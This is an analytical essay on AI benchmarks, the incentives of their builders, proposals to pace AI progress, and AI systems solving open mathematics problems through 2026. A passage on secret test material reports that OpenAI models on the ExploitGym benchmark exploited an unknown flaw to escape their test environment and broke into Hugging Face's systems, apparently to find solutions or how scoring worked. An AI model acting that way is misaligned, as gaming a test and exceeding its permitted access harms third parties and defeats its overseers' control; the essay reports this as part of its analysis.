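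OpenAI finished o3-mini at about the time Humanity's Last Exam came out, so the exam can hardly have influenced it. The model did best in the subjects where reasoning models had already improved most, and much of that performance came from OpenAI's earlier work on mathematics. The exam's builders had deliberately emphasized very hard mathematics, so a laboratory already training models on mathematics got a good part of its improvement without targeting the exam.

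Evidence that the exam affected research would show a laboratory buying specialist questions in neglected subjects such as classics, moving staff, or choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the exam. No laboratory has published such evidence. In the builders' announcement, the closest statement is from Summer Yue, then Scale AI's director of research, who said the exam provides "a roadmap for future research and development" by identifying gaps in AI's reasoning.

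Yue was describing a hope, and her employer, Scale AI, stood to profit from it. Scale sells laboratories the kind of expert-written material that a model with those gaps would need, and it recruits the experts through the same platform that supplied the exam's reviewers. In its company description at the foot of the announcement, Scale says "we are accelerating the progress of AI". Directly underneath, the Center for AI Safety gives its mission as reducing large-scale risks from AI. People also disputed whether a safety organisation should build such a test at all.

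The exam is well suited to guiding development because it is cheap to run and mark and has enough questions to reveal small gains. Any laboratory can run it privately as often as it likes, so outsiders would not see it being used this way. With FrontierMath, critics could at least use a contract to work out what each party was able to do.

The exam's builders kept back a private set of questions of similar quality and difficulty, and added a second one from later contributions, to detect whether developers had trained or tuned a model on the public questions. Such a model would do noticeably worse on the private ones. But according to the notes to the exam's leaderboard, which Phan and colleagues publish with Scale AI, they report no results on the private set. Publishing both scores for each new model would show more clearly than launch tables whether laboratories optimise for the exam.

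The leaderboard also reports calibration error, which received much less attention than accuracy. Each model states how confident it is in each answer, from 0% to 100%, and the builders compute an error that is large when a model is often confident and wrong. At launch, every model tested had an error above 70 points. By autumn 2026, most of the best models had errors between 20 and 51. Two models near the top of the leaderboard had almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. A user would be much safer with the model whose error was 20, because its stated confidence is a better guide to when it is likely to be wrong. The builders call calibration important, but they rank the models by accuracy, and companies put accuracy in their headlines.

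### From 13.4% to 61.4%

Scores on the exam have risen quickly, though evaluators used different questions and conditions. In the table below, text-only scores leave out the roughly 14% of questions that include an image.

| Date | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | text-only | 13.4% (o3-mini) |
| April 2025 | whole exam, early version | 18.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| February 2026 | whole exam | 48.4% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
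| Mid-2026 | text-only | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | text-only | 61.4% |

The builders' forecast that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025 was therefore only slightly early for the whole exam without tools. On the text-only questions, the best score rose by 48 points in about twenty months. If errors in the answer key limit the achievable score to about 85%, a model scoring 61.4% is solving roughly 72% of the questions with correct keys.

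The mid-2026 figure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. It used 2,158 text-only questions so that it could include models that cannot read images. The best score in autumn 2026 on the exam makers' own leaderboard, which covers all 2,500 questions, was 54.8%. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also replaced the models it uses as graders and noted that scores rose slightly as a result, so small changes from one season to the next may come from the grading rather than the models.

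Artificial Analysis also gave companies a reason to care about the exam apart from their own announcements. It ranks models by its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and in June 2026 the exam made up 12% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the exam's percentage enters the average directly, a gain of 10 points on the exam adds 1.2 points to the index. Anthropic led the ranking that month by nearly 5 points, so a competitor would have needed to gain about 42 points on the exam to catch up without improving on the other tests. The index therefore gives laboratories a reason not to neglect the exam, but little reason to concentrate on it.

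Artificial Analysis changed later versions of the index in response to the suspicion that companies were tuning models to public tests. In September, it dropped GPQA because models had saturated it, and it gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The version released on 28 October was the first to give 60% of its weight to private questions or hidden answers, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, 2026).

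In September 2025 the builders of Humanity's Last Exam promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending so that researchers could move to it when models approached the limit of the original. On 17 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a successor, cleaned up after a year of internal checks and outside comments. It also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. The changes make the exam more useful as a measure and as a target, but leave fewer private questions that could reveal overfitting.

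Artificial Analysis's October index used HLE-Diamond instead of the original exam and gave it 10% of the total. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. It includes 272 questions with images, and models that cannot read images are still scored on them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, higher than the best text-only score on the old exam. Removing wrong answers from the key would raise scores even if the remaining questions were harder, but the mix of questions changed too, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two sets directly.

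HLE-Diamond is also one of the non-private parts of the new index. IT之家 reports that the best model from a Chinese company, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 37% on it, 31 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The site partly attributes the wider gap between open and closed models on the new index to the switch to private questions, which removed points developers had gained by optimising for public ones. That cannot explain the gap on HLE-Diamond, because both companies could have studied its questions.

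## April 2025 to December 2026: the builders' answers to the charge

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to start Mechanize with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who had also worked at Epoch AI. A fourth Epoch AI employee went with them. Three months earlier, Besiroglu had apologised for how Epoch AI handled OpenAI's part in FrontierMath.

The founders announced that Mechanize would make simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy", which they wanted as soon as possible. In a simulated workplace, a model attempts a task with the software people use in a real job, and a program checks the result. Developers can use the same simulation as a benchmark or as a source of verifiable rewards for training. People who had built tests at Epoch AI were therefore well placed to build training material. Mechanize was still hiring in November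 2026, when it advertised base salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for software engineers in a sponsor's notice in Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*.

### The complaint about Epoch AI

People worried about AI risk criticised the move on their online forums. Epoch AI had looked for donors and staff there, and much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for AI safety work. Some felt that money meant to reduce risk had supported people who would now increase it. One critic extended the complaint to FrontierMath, arguing that building a test of something people still do better than AI gives laboratories a target to optimise for. Others asked whether Mechanize would have to pay for any work its founders had done at Epoch AI.

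Defenders replied that Epoch AI had never been a safety organisation, and that the founders had deceived nobody because they had said in public for some time that they thought the dangers were overstated and the economic gains enormous. One defender added that start-ups with grand aims usually fail. That is a fair reason to expect little from Mechanize, but it does not answer the complaint about benchmarks.

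Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in the discussion that he had started the organisation to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On X he had put the chance that AI turns out badly for humanity at 15% but said he still supported faster development, partly because his older relatives might live to benefit. He would refuse a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He stressed that these were his own views and that his staff held many others.

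### Neutrality and the new rules

Sevilla set out Epoch AI's formal position in *What is Epoch?* (5 June 2025). He acknowledged that many of its projects may help advance AI, including its work with OpenAI on a mathematics benchmark. He called the organisation "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for society. Epoch AI will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down "as long as their primary purpose is to advance the public understanding of AI."

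This rule tests a project's purpose but sets no limit on its side effects. A project that told the public very little and sped up AI a great deal would pass, as long as its builders sincerely meant to inform people. Someone who thinks faster AI is dangerous would also require that the information be worth the lost time. Epoch AI cannot easily add that condition, because it would first have to take a view on whether losing the time is bad.

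Sevilla argued that FrontierMath had been worthwhile because it had become a popular measure of AI capabilities. Popularity shows that people wanted the information, but not that anyone used it to make a better decision. It also makes a benchmark an attractive target.

On Mechanize, Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI is not a "company incubator" and that staff will sometimes leave to act on their own beliefs. He also gave an example in the opposite direction. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, had left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users. Sevilla said Epoch AI may negotiate a fair price with former staff who want to make money from work they did there.

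Sevilla also said Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access, either by publishing a benchmark or by selling controlled access to any company. He repeated Epoch AI's January promises to tell contributors and the public who pays for a benchmark, and admitted that the organization had disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath only to contributors who asked.

The rules did not apply to FrontierMath or its fourth tier, which was still in preparation, and Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's sole access had reduced confidence in the company's scores. *Open Problems*, which Epoch AI owns, was built under the new rules. Equal access removes one company's advantage but does not address the objection to any laboratory having the test.

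### Should safety organisations build these tests?

The objection is stronger when the builder exists to reduce the risks of AI, as the Center for AI Safety does. It came up in a July 2025 online exchange about FutureHouse's finding that many answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong. One participant wanted more such audits because they improve measurement cheaply. Another replied that benchmarks are how people optimise for capabilities and had been a core method of improving AI for at least ten years. This person wrote that measuring capabilities is "a distraction at best" for someone trying to make very powerful AI safe.

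The discussion narrowed the disagreement. A defender of testing pointed out that decision makers need to know how close AI is to helping with bioterrorism or cybercrime, and thought researchers working towards general AI were unlikely to optimise for such tests. The defender called tests of automated AI research "much dicier", because laboratories do want that ability. The critic still expected some laboratories to optimise for general chemistry and biology tasks, but felt much better about tests specific to malicious use. Both thought Humanity's Last Exam was worse in this respect because it is generic.

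That seems the right place to draw the line. A laboratory gains little commercially from a model that is better at making pathogens, and a government that learns of such a model has an obvious reason to act. By contrast, every company wants a higher score on a broad academic exam, and no score makes a particular response necessary.

Neither Dan Hendrycks nor the Center for AI Safety appears to have replied directly to this charge in public. The closest thing to an answer is the exam's stated purpose, to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point. The center released a successor in September 2026, so it evidently did not accept that the work was a mistake.

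### "Decision makers need the information"

The argument for informing people is that without outside work, as Sevilla put it, a few people inside the companies would hold most of the information about AI, and everyone else would have a limited and delayed view. The companies' own assessments are not a good substitute. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk.

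Hard tests also reveal changes in the speed of progress. In late 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI itself probably accounted for most of the gain. One measure was Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Such an index can only register faster progress if some of its tests are still hard enough to separate the newest models.

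Epoch AI's benchmark builders make the same point about cost. In a 2026 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, the host said that builders now spend millions of dollars on tests that may last a year or two. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer there, said that if every other test were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated test would have something extremely valuable. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, thought that even a test that models master on its release day is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

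The best objection is that information from benchmarks doesn't change what decision makers do. When a new benchmark appeared in early 2025, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote that no scientific result "will do the advocacy work for us". Another critic noted that nobody had agreed in advance what should happen when a model reached a given score. A defender answered that tests also help experts understand the state of AI, whether or not politicians listen.

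Events in 2026 support Elmore more than the builders. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discuss why that attack got the public's attention when years of warnings about extinction had not. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had worked on capability evaluations for three years, said the recent pace of progress had still been "a shock". If the tests didn't prepare him for that pace, they probably didn't prepare government ministers either.

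People also disagree about whether the scores are accurate enough to be informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. He blames benchmarks' need for tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy ones.

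Adamczewski built MirrorCode, in which a model must reproduce an existing program exactly, using its documentation and trying it out. He meant it to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks before its release. They reproduced one program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. He thought the precise instructions helped, because they let a model tell how far it had got. Most engineering work does not come with a complete specification, so this result does not show that AI can do weeks of an engineer's work in general.

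### "Someone else would build it"

A laboratory that wants a hard test can pay for one. OpenAI could probably have obtained something like FrontierMath within about six months without Epoch AI, and companies including Mechanize now sell such material. If a laboratory will get the test anyway, a safety organisation that refuses to build it delays AI very little and loses its say over how the test works and who sees the results.

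The same reasoning also shrinks the benefit, so a builder who calls the speed-up inevitable cannot take full credit for the information the test provides. Suppose, only for illustration, that a test makes progress 1% faster while it is the only one of its kind, and that a competitor would have released an equivalent six months later. The builder has brought later capabilities forward by 1% of six months, or about two days, and has given the public six months of scores it would not otherwise have had. If the competitor would have released its test only one month later, the speed-up falls to about seven hours and the public gains one month of scores.

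The builders can still fairly argue that their test was better than the one that would have replaced it. Epoch AI ran FrontierMath on many companies' models and published the scores, whereas a laboratory that made its own test might have published only its good scores. This advantage was smaller while OpenAI had most of the benchmark's answers.

The critic in the exchange on Humanity's Last Exam accepted that someone else would build the test, but concluded that people who care about safety should leave it to those who don't and work on problems that nobody else will solve.

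### "The speed of the transition matters more than its date"

Some people in AI safety care less about when AI overtakes human researchers than about how quickly it does so. They would consider it safer for AI to begin matching researchers in 2030 and take three years to leave them far behind than to begin in 2031 and take six months, because governments and researchers would have time to study each generation of systems before the next arrived. On this view, a test that makes early progress happen sooner would do little harm and might do good by giving warning.

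Shantanu Jain of OpenAI expressed a similar worry in 2026, saying it might be best "for the future to not arrive all at once" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*). In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan think that with the right preparation, AI might advance faster than it does today while people still manage the risks of automated research.

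This defence holds only if a test changes the date of the transition but not its speed, which is doubtful for tests of hard reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November 2026 that one of the company's newer models had suddenly begun to solve open mathematical problems that staff had been posing to its models for over a year. He thought a similar burst of discoveries in research on improving AI models was conceivable as soon as 2027. If skill at mathematics and skill at AI research grow together, a benchmark that sped up progress in mathematics may also shorten the transition. METR's estimate suggests that progress was already speeding up by late 2026, so this defence is stronger for a test from 2024 than for a new one.

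The date AI arrives matters too, because preparation takes time. A government that needs four years to write rules and train inspectors has a year less to do it if AI arrives a year sooner, however gradual the change is after that. Sevilla agrees that the date matters but thinks an earlier one is better.

### "Private tests avoid the harm"

If a benchmark's builder keeps the questions private and scores only finished models, developers cannot tune their models against it. The defender of testing in the July 2025 exchange thought private benchmarks "seem solid" for this reason.

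This defence has the clearest mechanism of any of the defences, but none of the three tests fully meets its conditions. OpenAI has most of FrontierMath, most of Humanity's Last Exam is public, and ARC Prize publishes many practice puzzles because it wants people to work on them. Secrecy also does not reduce the prestige of a good score.

Scoring only released models also has a drawback, because it can miss a speed-up. The METR investigation found the speed-up at Anthropic by including models that the company had not released, and Mowshowitz says that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed. To detect such a speed-up, an outside tester would have to work inside the laboratory before release, where the staff could learn from the results. Epoch AI was considering such work in 2025 but feared that confidentiality agreements would stop it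 from publishing what it learned.

Models can also go after the secret material. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software attacks. By the company's first account, the models focused so heavily on solving it that they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Outside investigators later thought the models were mostly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Either way, a builder can no longer assume that only developers might try to get round the test.

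### Pacing, and what to measure

In late July 2026, about a week after that disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatories at one count, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, though Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported the letter as a call to do so. They did not all agree on whether to use the tools. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked reaction.

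One signatory was Summer Yue, who had promoted Humanity's Last Exam at Scale AI as a roadmap for research and now works on alignment and risk at Meta. Her signature is consistent with her earlier work, because an agreement to pace AI needs a way to measure how far each company has got. That gives the builders a better argument than any they had in 2025. Critics had said nobody acted on benchmark scores, but a government or group of companies with a limit to enforce would act on a measurement. The argument depends on a suitable measurement, though, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who appeared on ChinaTalk, thinks nobody can measure the frontier.

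In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests that companies track and publish how well their base models predict text, before any further training in reasoning or conversation. He made the proposal on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a held-out set, which for OpenAI is its own internal code. For each token, the tester takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The log-perplexity is the average of these logarithms with the sign reversed, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, assuming natural logarithms.

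| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful chains of thought |
| about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | new capabilities, not yet known |

He wants companies to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reach a safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's practice of monitoring models by reading their chains of thought. Laboratories normally try to improve a benchmark score as far as they can, but here they would stop at the agreed value. Publishing perplexity figures probably creates little new incentive to lower them, because laboratories have tried to do that for years. It does help competitors. Pachocki admits that the figures show them where OpenAI stands, and they also now know roughly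 where OpenAI expects the next new abilities to appear.

Perplexity leaves out much of what has made models more capable. Pachocki himself notes that chains of thought do not lower it. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI released o1 and o3 in that period, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of their gains. Such a limit would also give companies a reason to move effort from base models to the later training that perplexity misses, so anyone enforcing it would still need hard capability tests.

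Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its own base model only because it had OpenAI's permission to use the same data and divides text the same way. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki proposed no value for the first limit and no date for agreeing on one.

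## July 2025 to December 2026: from olympiad problems to unsolved mathematics

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students write out full proofs. The same month, Epoch AI released FrontierMath's fourth tier, whose research-level problems still had short answers that a program could check. By December 2026 AI had mastered that tier, and AI companies were publishing proofs of statements that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

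### Three people and two months

Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, the core of OpenAI's olympiad team, told Sequoia Capital that Wei had been developing a new training technique for some time and that the final effort before the contest took about two months. The three relied on much larger groups at OpenAI that trained and ran the underlying models. Some colleagues were sceptical, and two months before the contest one put the chance of a gold medal below one in three.

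Early progress on "hard-to-verify tasks" encouraged the team. An olympiad proof can run to several pages, and two correct proofs of the same statement may share no steps, so a program cannot mark one against an answer key. OpenAI has not explained how it rewarded good proofs in training. It hired former olympiad medallists to mark the model's contest answers, and the three who marked each proof agreed in every case. The model solved five of the six problems. On the sixth it used a lot of computing power and then reported that it had no answer.

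Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had earned its silver-medal score in 2024 with proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step, so the system could be rewarded for a whole proof that had been verified. In 2025 the company used a version of Gemini called Deep Think, which worked entirely in ordinary language and also reached the gold-medal standard. Brown said OpenAI had avoided Lean because it wanted general reasoning ability. Wei added that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than formal proof.

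These accounts suggest that short-answer tests were not driving this work by 2025. FrontierMath grades only a final answer, such as a number or similar object, and not the argument behind it, so it could not measure what Wei's team was trying to improve. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online essay from early 2025, reports that FrontierMath scores did not match its author's own tests of the models and says this format was probably the main reason.

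A public goal probably helped. Sonya Huang, who interviewed the team, recalled that an olympiad gold medal was on the slides Sam Altman showed her firm in 2021, and the contest date gave the team a deadline. But the olympiad has been a contest for people since 1959, so no AI organisation had to create this goal.

### From 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4

Scores on FrontierMath's fourth tier rose from almost nothing to almost everything in fourteen months.

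| Date | Version of Tier 4 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | original | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | original | 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| January 2026 | original | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| May 2026 | original | 48% |
| September 2026 | corrected | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Much of the last step, an apparent doubling of the models' score in four months, came from changes to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven.

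If all 19 of those problems had wrong answer keys, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 60% on the original version, and a score of 48% would have been almost four-fifths of the maximum. The actual maximum was probably somewhat higher, because some of the faults may not have affected the answer.

The scores also come from different test conditions. Models tested in July 2025 could use only a tenth of the tokens that Epoch AI allowed from November. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it*, Epoch AI obtained GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% by entering the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand, because its usual connection had technical problems. Chance also affects the scores because there are so few problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two Epoch AI runs, but not all the same six. At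 a score of 48%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 private problems, which raises the question of whether Astra had seen the answers, but its score largely rules this out. Two of the 43 corrected problems are public and do not count, so 97.6% means that Astra solved 40 out of 41. At least 13 of those 41 are problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Unless Epoch AI has since shared more solutions, Astra solved at least 12 problems whose answers OpenAI did not have.

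By 12 September Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

### Unsolved problems as a test

Epoch AI had already started on a replacement. In early 2026 it released a pilot version of *Open Problems*, a collection of questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. It chose problems whose solutions a program can check without anyone reading a proof. This suits questions that ask for an explicit object, such as a counterexample, but excludes much of mathematics.

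The second replacement covers full proofs. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps an online catalogue of them. When Epoch AI prepared its test, 652 of the 1,217 entries were unsolved. Bloom picked 68 that he considered important and difficult, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre.

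Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) includes the question of how many colours it takes to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The question makes up three of the 68 entries, one for each possible answer, and a model can score by proving or disproving any of them. The model must write the proof in Lean, and it gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

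GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. It solved two of the five reliably, in six out of six and four out of four attempts, but solved two others only once in three tries. Another 172 attempts on the remaining 63 problems all failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

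The test is harder than ordinary research because it requires proofs in Lean. A proof on paper can cite any known theorem, but a Lean proof can cite only theorems that someone has already formalised. OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of an Erdős conjecture took 18 pages, and its Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Astra's 3% therefore probably understates how many of these problems it could solve if it could write ordinary proofs for a mathematician to check.

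The Erdős set is a poor guide for daily development. One pass costs about $20,000, and Astra solves two problems in a pass. In independent runs, a new version would have to solve about nine for the improvement to be statistically significant. Brown predicted a related difficulty in 2025, saying that developers would have to wait a month for the result of a test on which a model thinks for a month.

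The set is more useful for putting companies' announcements in context. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) draws on a lecture in which Terence Tao objected that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Outsiders then know how many problems an AI solved, but not how many it tried, how much the attempts cost or how much people helped.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten open problems, using tokens worth about $2,000 in total. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Brown also mentioned unsuccessful attempts at other major problems. The $2,000 apparently covers only the search for the ten solutions, whereas Epoch AI's $220,000 for five includes every failure and the work of writing the proofs in Lean, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

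### Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts

In the 2025 interview, Wei said that the Millennium Prize Problems were "still very far away". The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000. On 8 September 2026, a little more than a year after the interview, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved one of them.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof describes a fluid at rest that a smooth outside force sets in motion. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti", and its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. The institute's official wording accepts four possible results, and OpenAI's proof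 covers the two in which an outside force may act on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they tried the model on all the open ones. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

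The agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. It gave groups of agents different approaches, then collected and shared their most useful ideas. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found a proof about 88 hours after the start. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

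Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion, or about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The dispute over credit was with two mathematicians whose work had prompted the rumour.

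Mathematicians generally believe the proof is correct, but they have learned little from it so far. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to gain any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), reported OpenAI's warning that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The release included solutions to many of Epoch AI's Erdős problems. By 29 October Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 as solved, so someone other than its testers had solved at least 12. Less than two months after the benchmark's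 launch, its top official score was still 3%, because Epoch AI could test only the models that companies gave it.

A larger claim followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and he admits he doesn't fully understand it.

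Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement it contains, so people must still check that the statement matches the real problem. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and specialists had reviewed it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November, after several independent programs had checked the code.

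The results had reached different stages of verification by early December:

| Result | State of verification |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | checked in Lean; mathematicians still studying the argument |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | many checked in Lean; the rest may contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | checked in Lean and independently certified |
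| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | no outside confirmation reported |

The last of these is a 79-page paper, also from 20 November. In late November it still depended on an unreleased numerical certificate, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers a prize, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The institute therefore could not have settled any of these claims by December.

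### Who reached research mathematics first

If hard benchmarks led the companies into research mathematics, the benchmarks should have come first. The dates mostly show the opposite.

| Date | AI companies | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | olympiad gold medals | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Early 2026 | – | *Open Problems* (pilot) |
| 20 May 2026 | OpenAI disproves an Erdős conjecture from 1946 | – |
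| 19 July 2026 | Alpöge, using Claude, finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra | – |
| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI's ten open problems | – |
| 1 September 2026 | – | Erdős set |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | – |

*Open Problems* is the one test that might have led AI's move to unsolved mathematics. It came out months before OpenAI's result in May, and OpenAI bought access to the programs that check its solutions. But Epoch AI noted in its launch post that AI had already solved several open Erdős problems, and it built the collection partly to show whether such results were meaningful. Attempts to solve Erdős problems with AI had increased sharply by the end of 2025.

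Epoch AI was following AI companies' progress when it created the Erdős set. It launched the set after all three of the summer's results and acknowledged that the most impressive work had come from inside those companies. It also took 50 of the set's 68 Lean statements from a library that Google DeepMind maintains.

The companies give other reasons for their choices. OpenAI found its disproof of the 1946 conjecture during internal testing, according to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*, and it took on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour. Tao called those problems "lighthouses" that attract scientists' efforts, Smithsonian magazine reports. They attracted OpenAI's effort much as critics expect a prestigious AI benchmark to, but mathematicians had chosen them 26 years earlier.

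Research mathematics has hundreds of famous open problems that need no answer key, so another list gives a company little that it could not find itself. Epoch AI's sets mainly add a fixed budget and a record of failures, which inform the public much more than they help developers.

Benchmarks may still have helped earlier in the process. OpenAI gave two reasons for trying the Millennium problems, one of which was its new model's "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks, including mathematics". It did not name those benchmarks. FrontierMath may have been among them, but it could hardly have shown how much better the new model was, because Astra was close to a perfect score on Tier 4.

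### A warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. The agencies did not identify the systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

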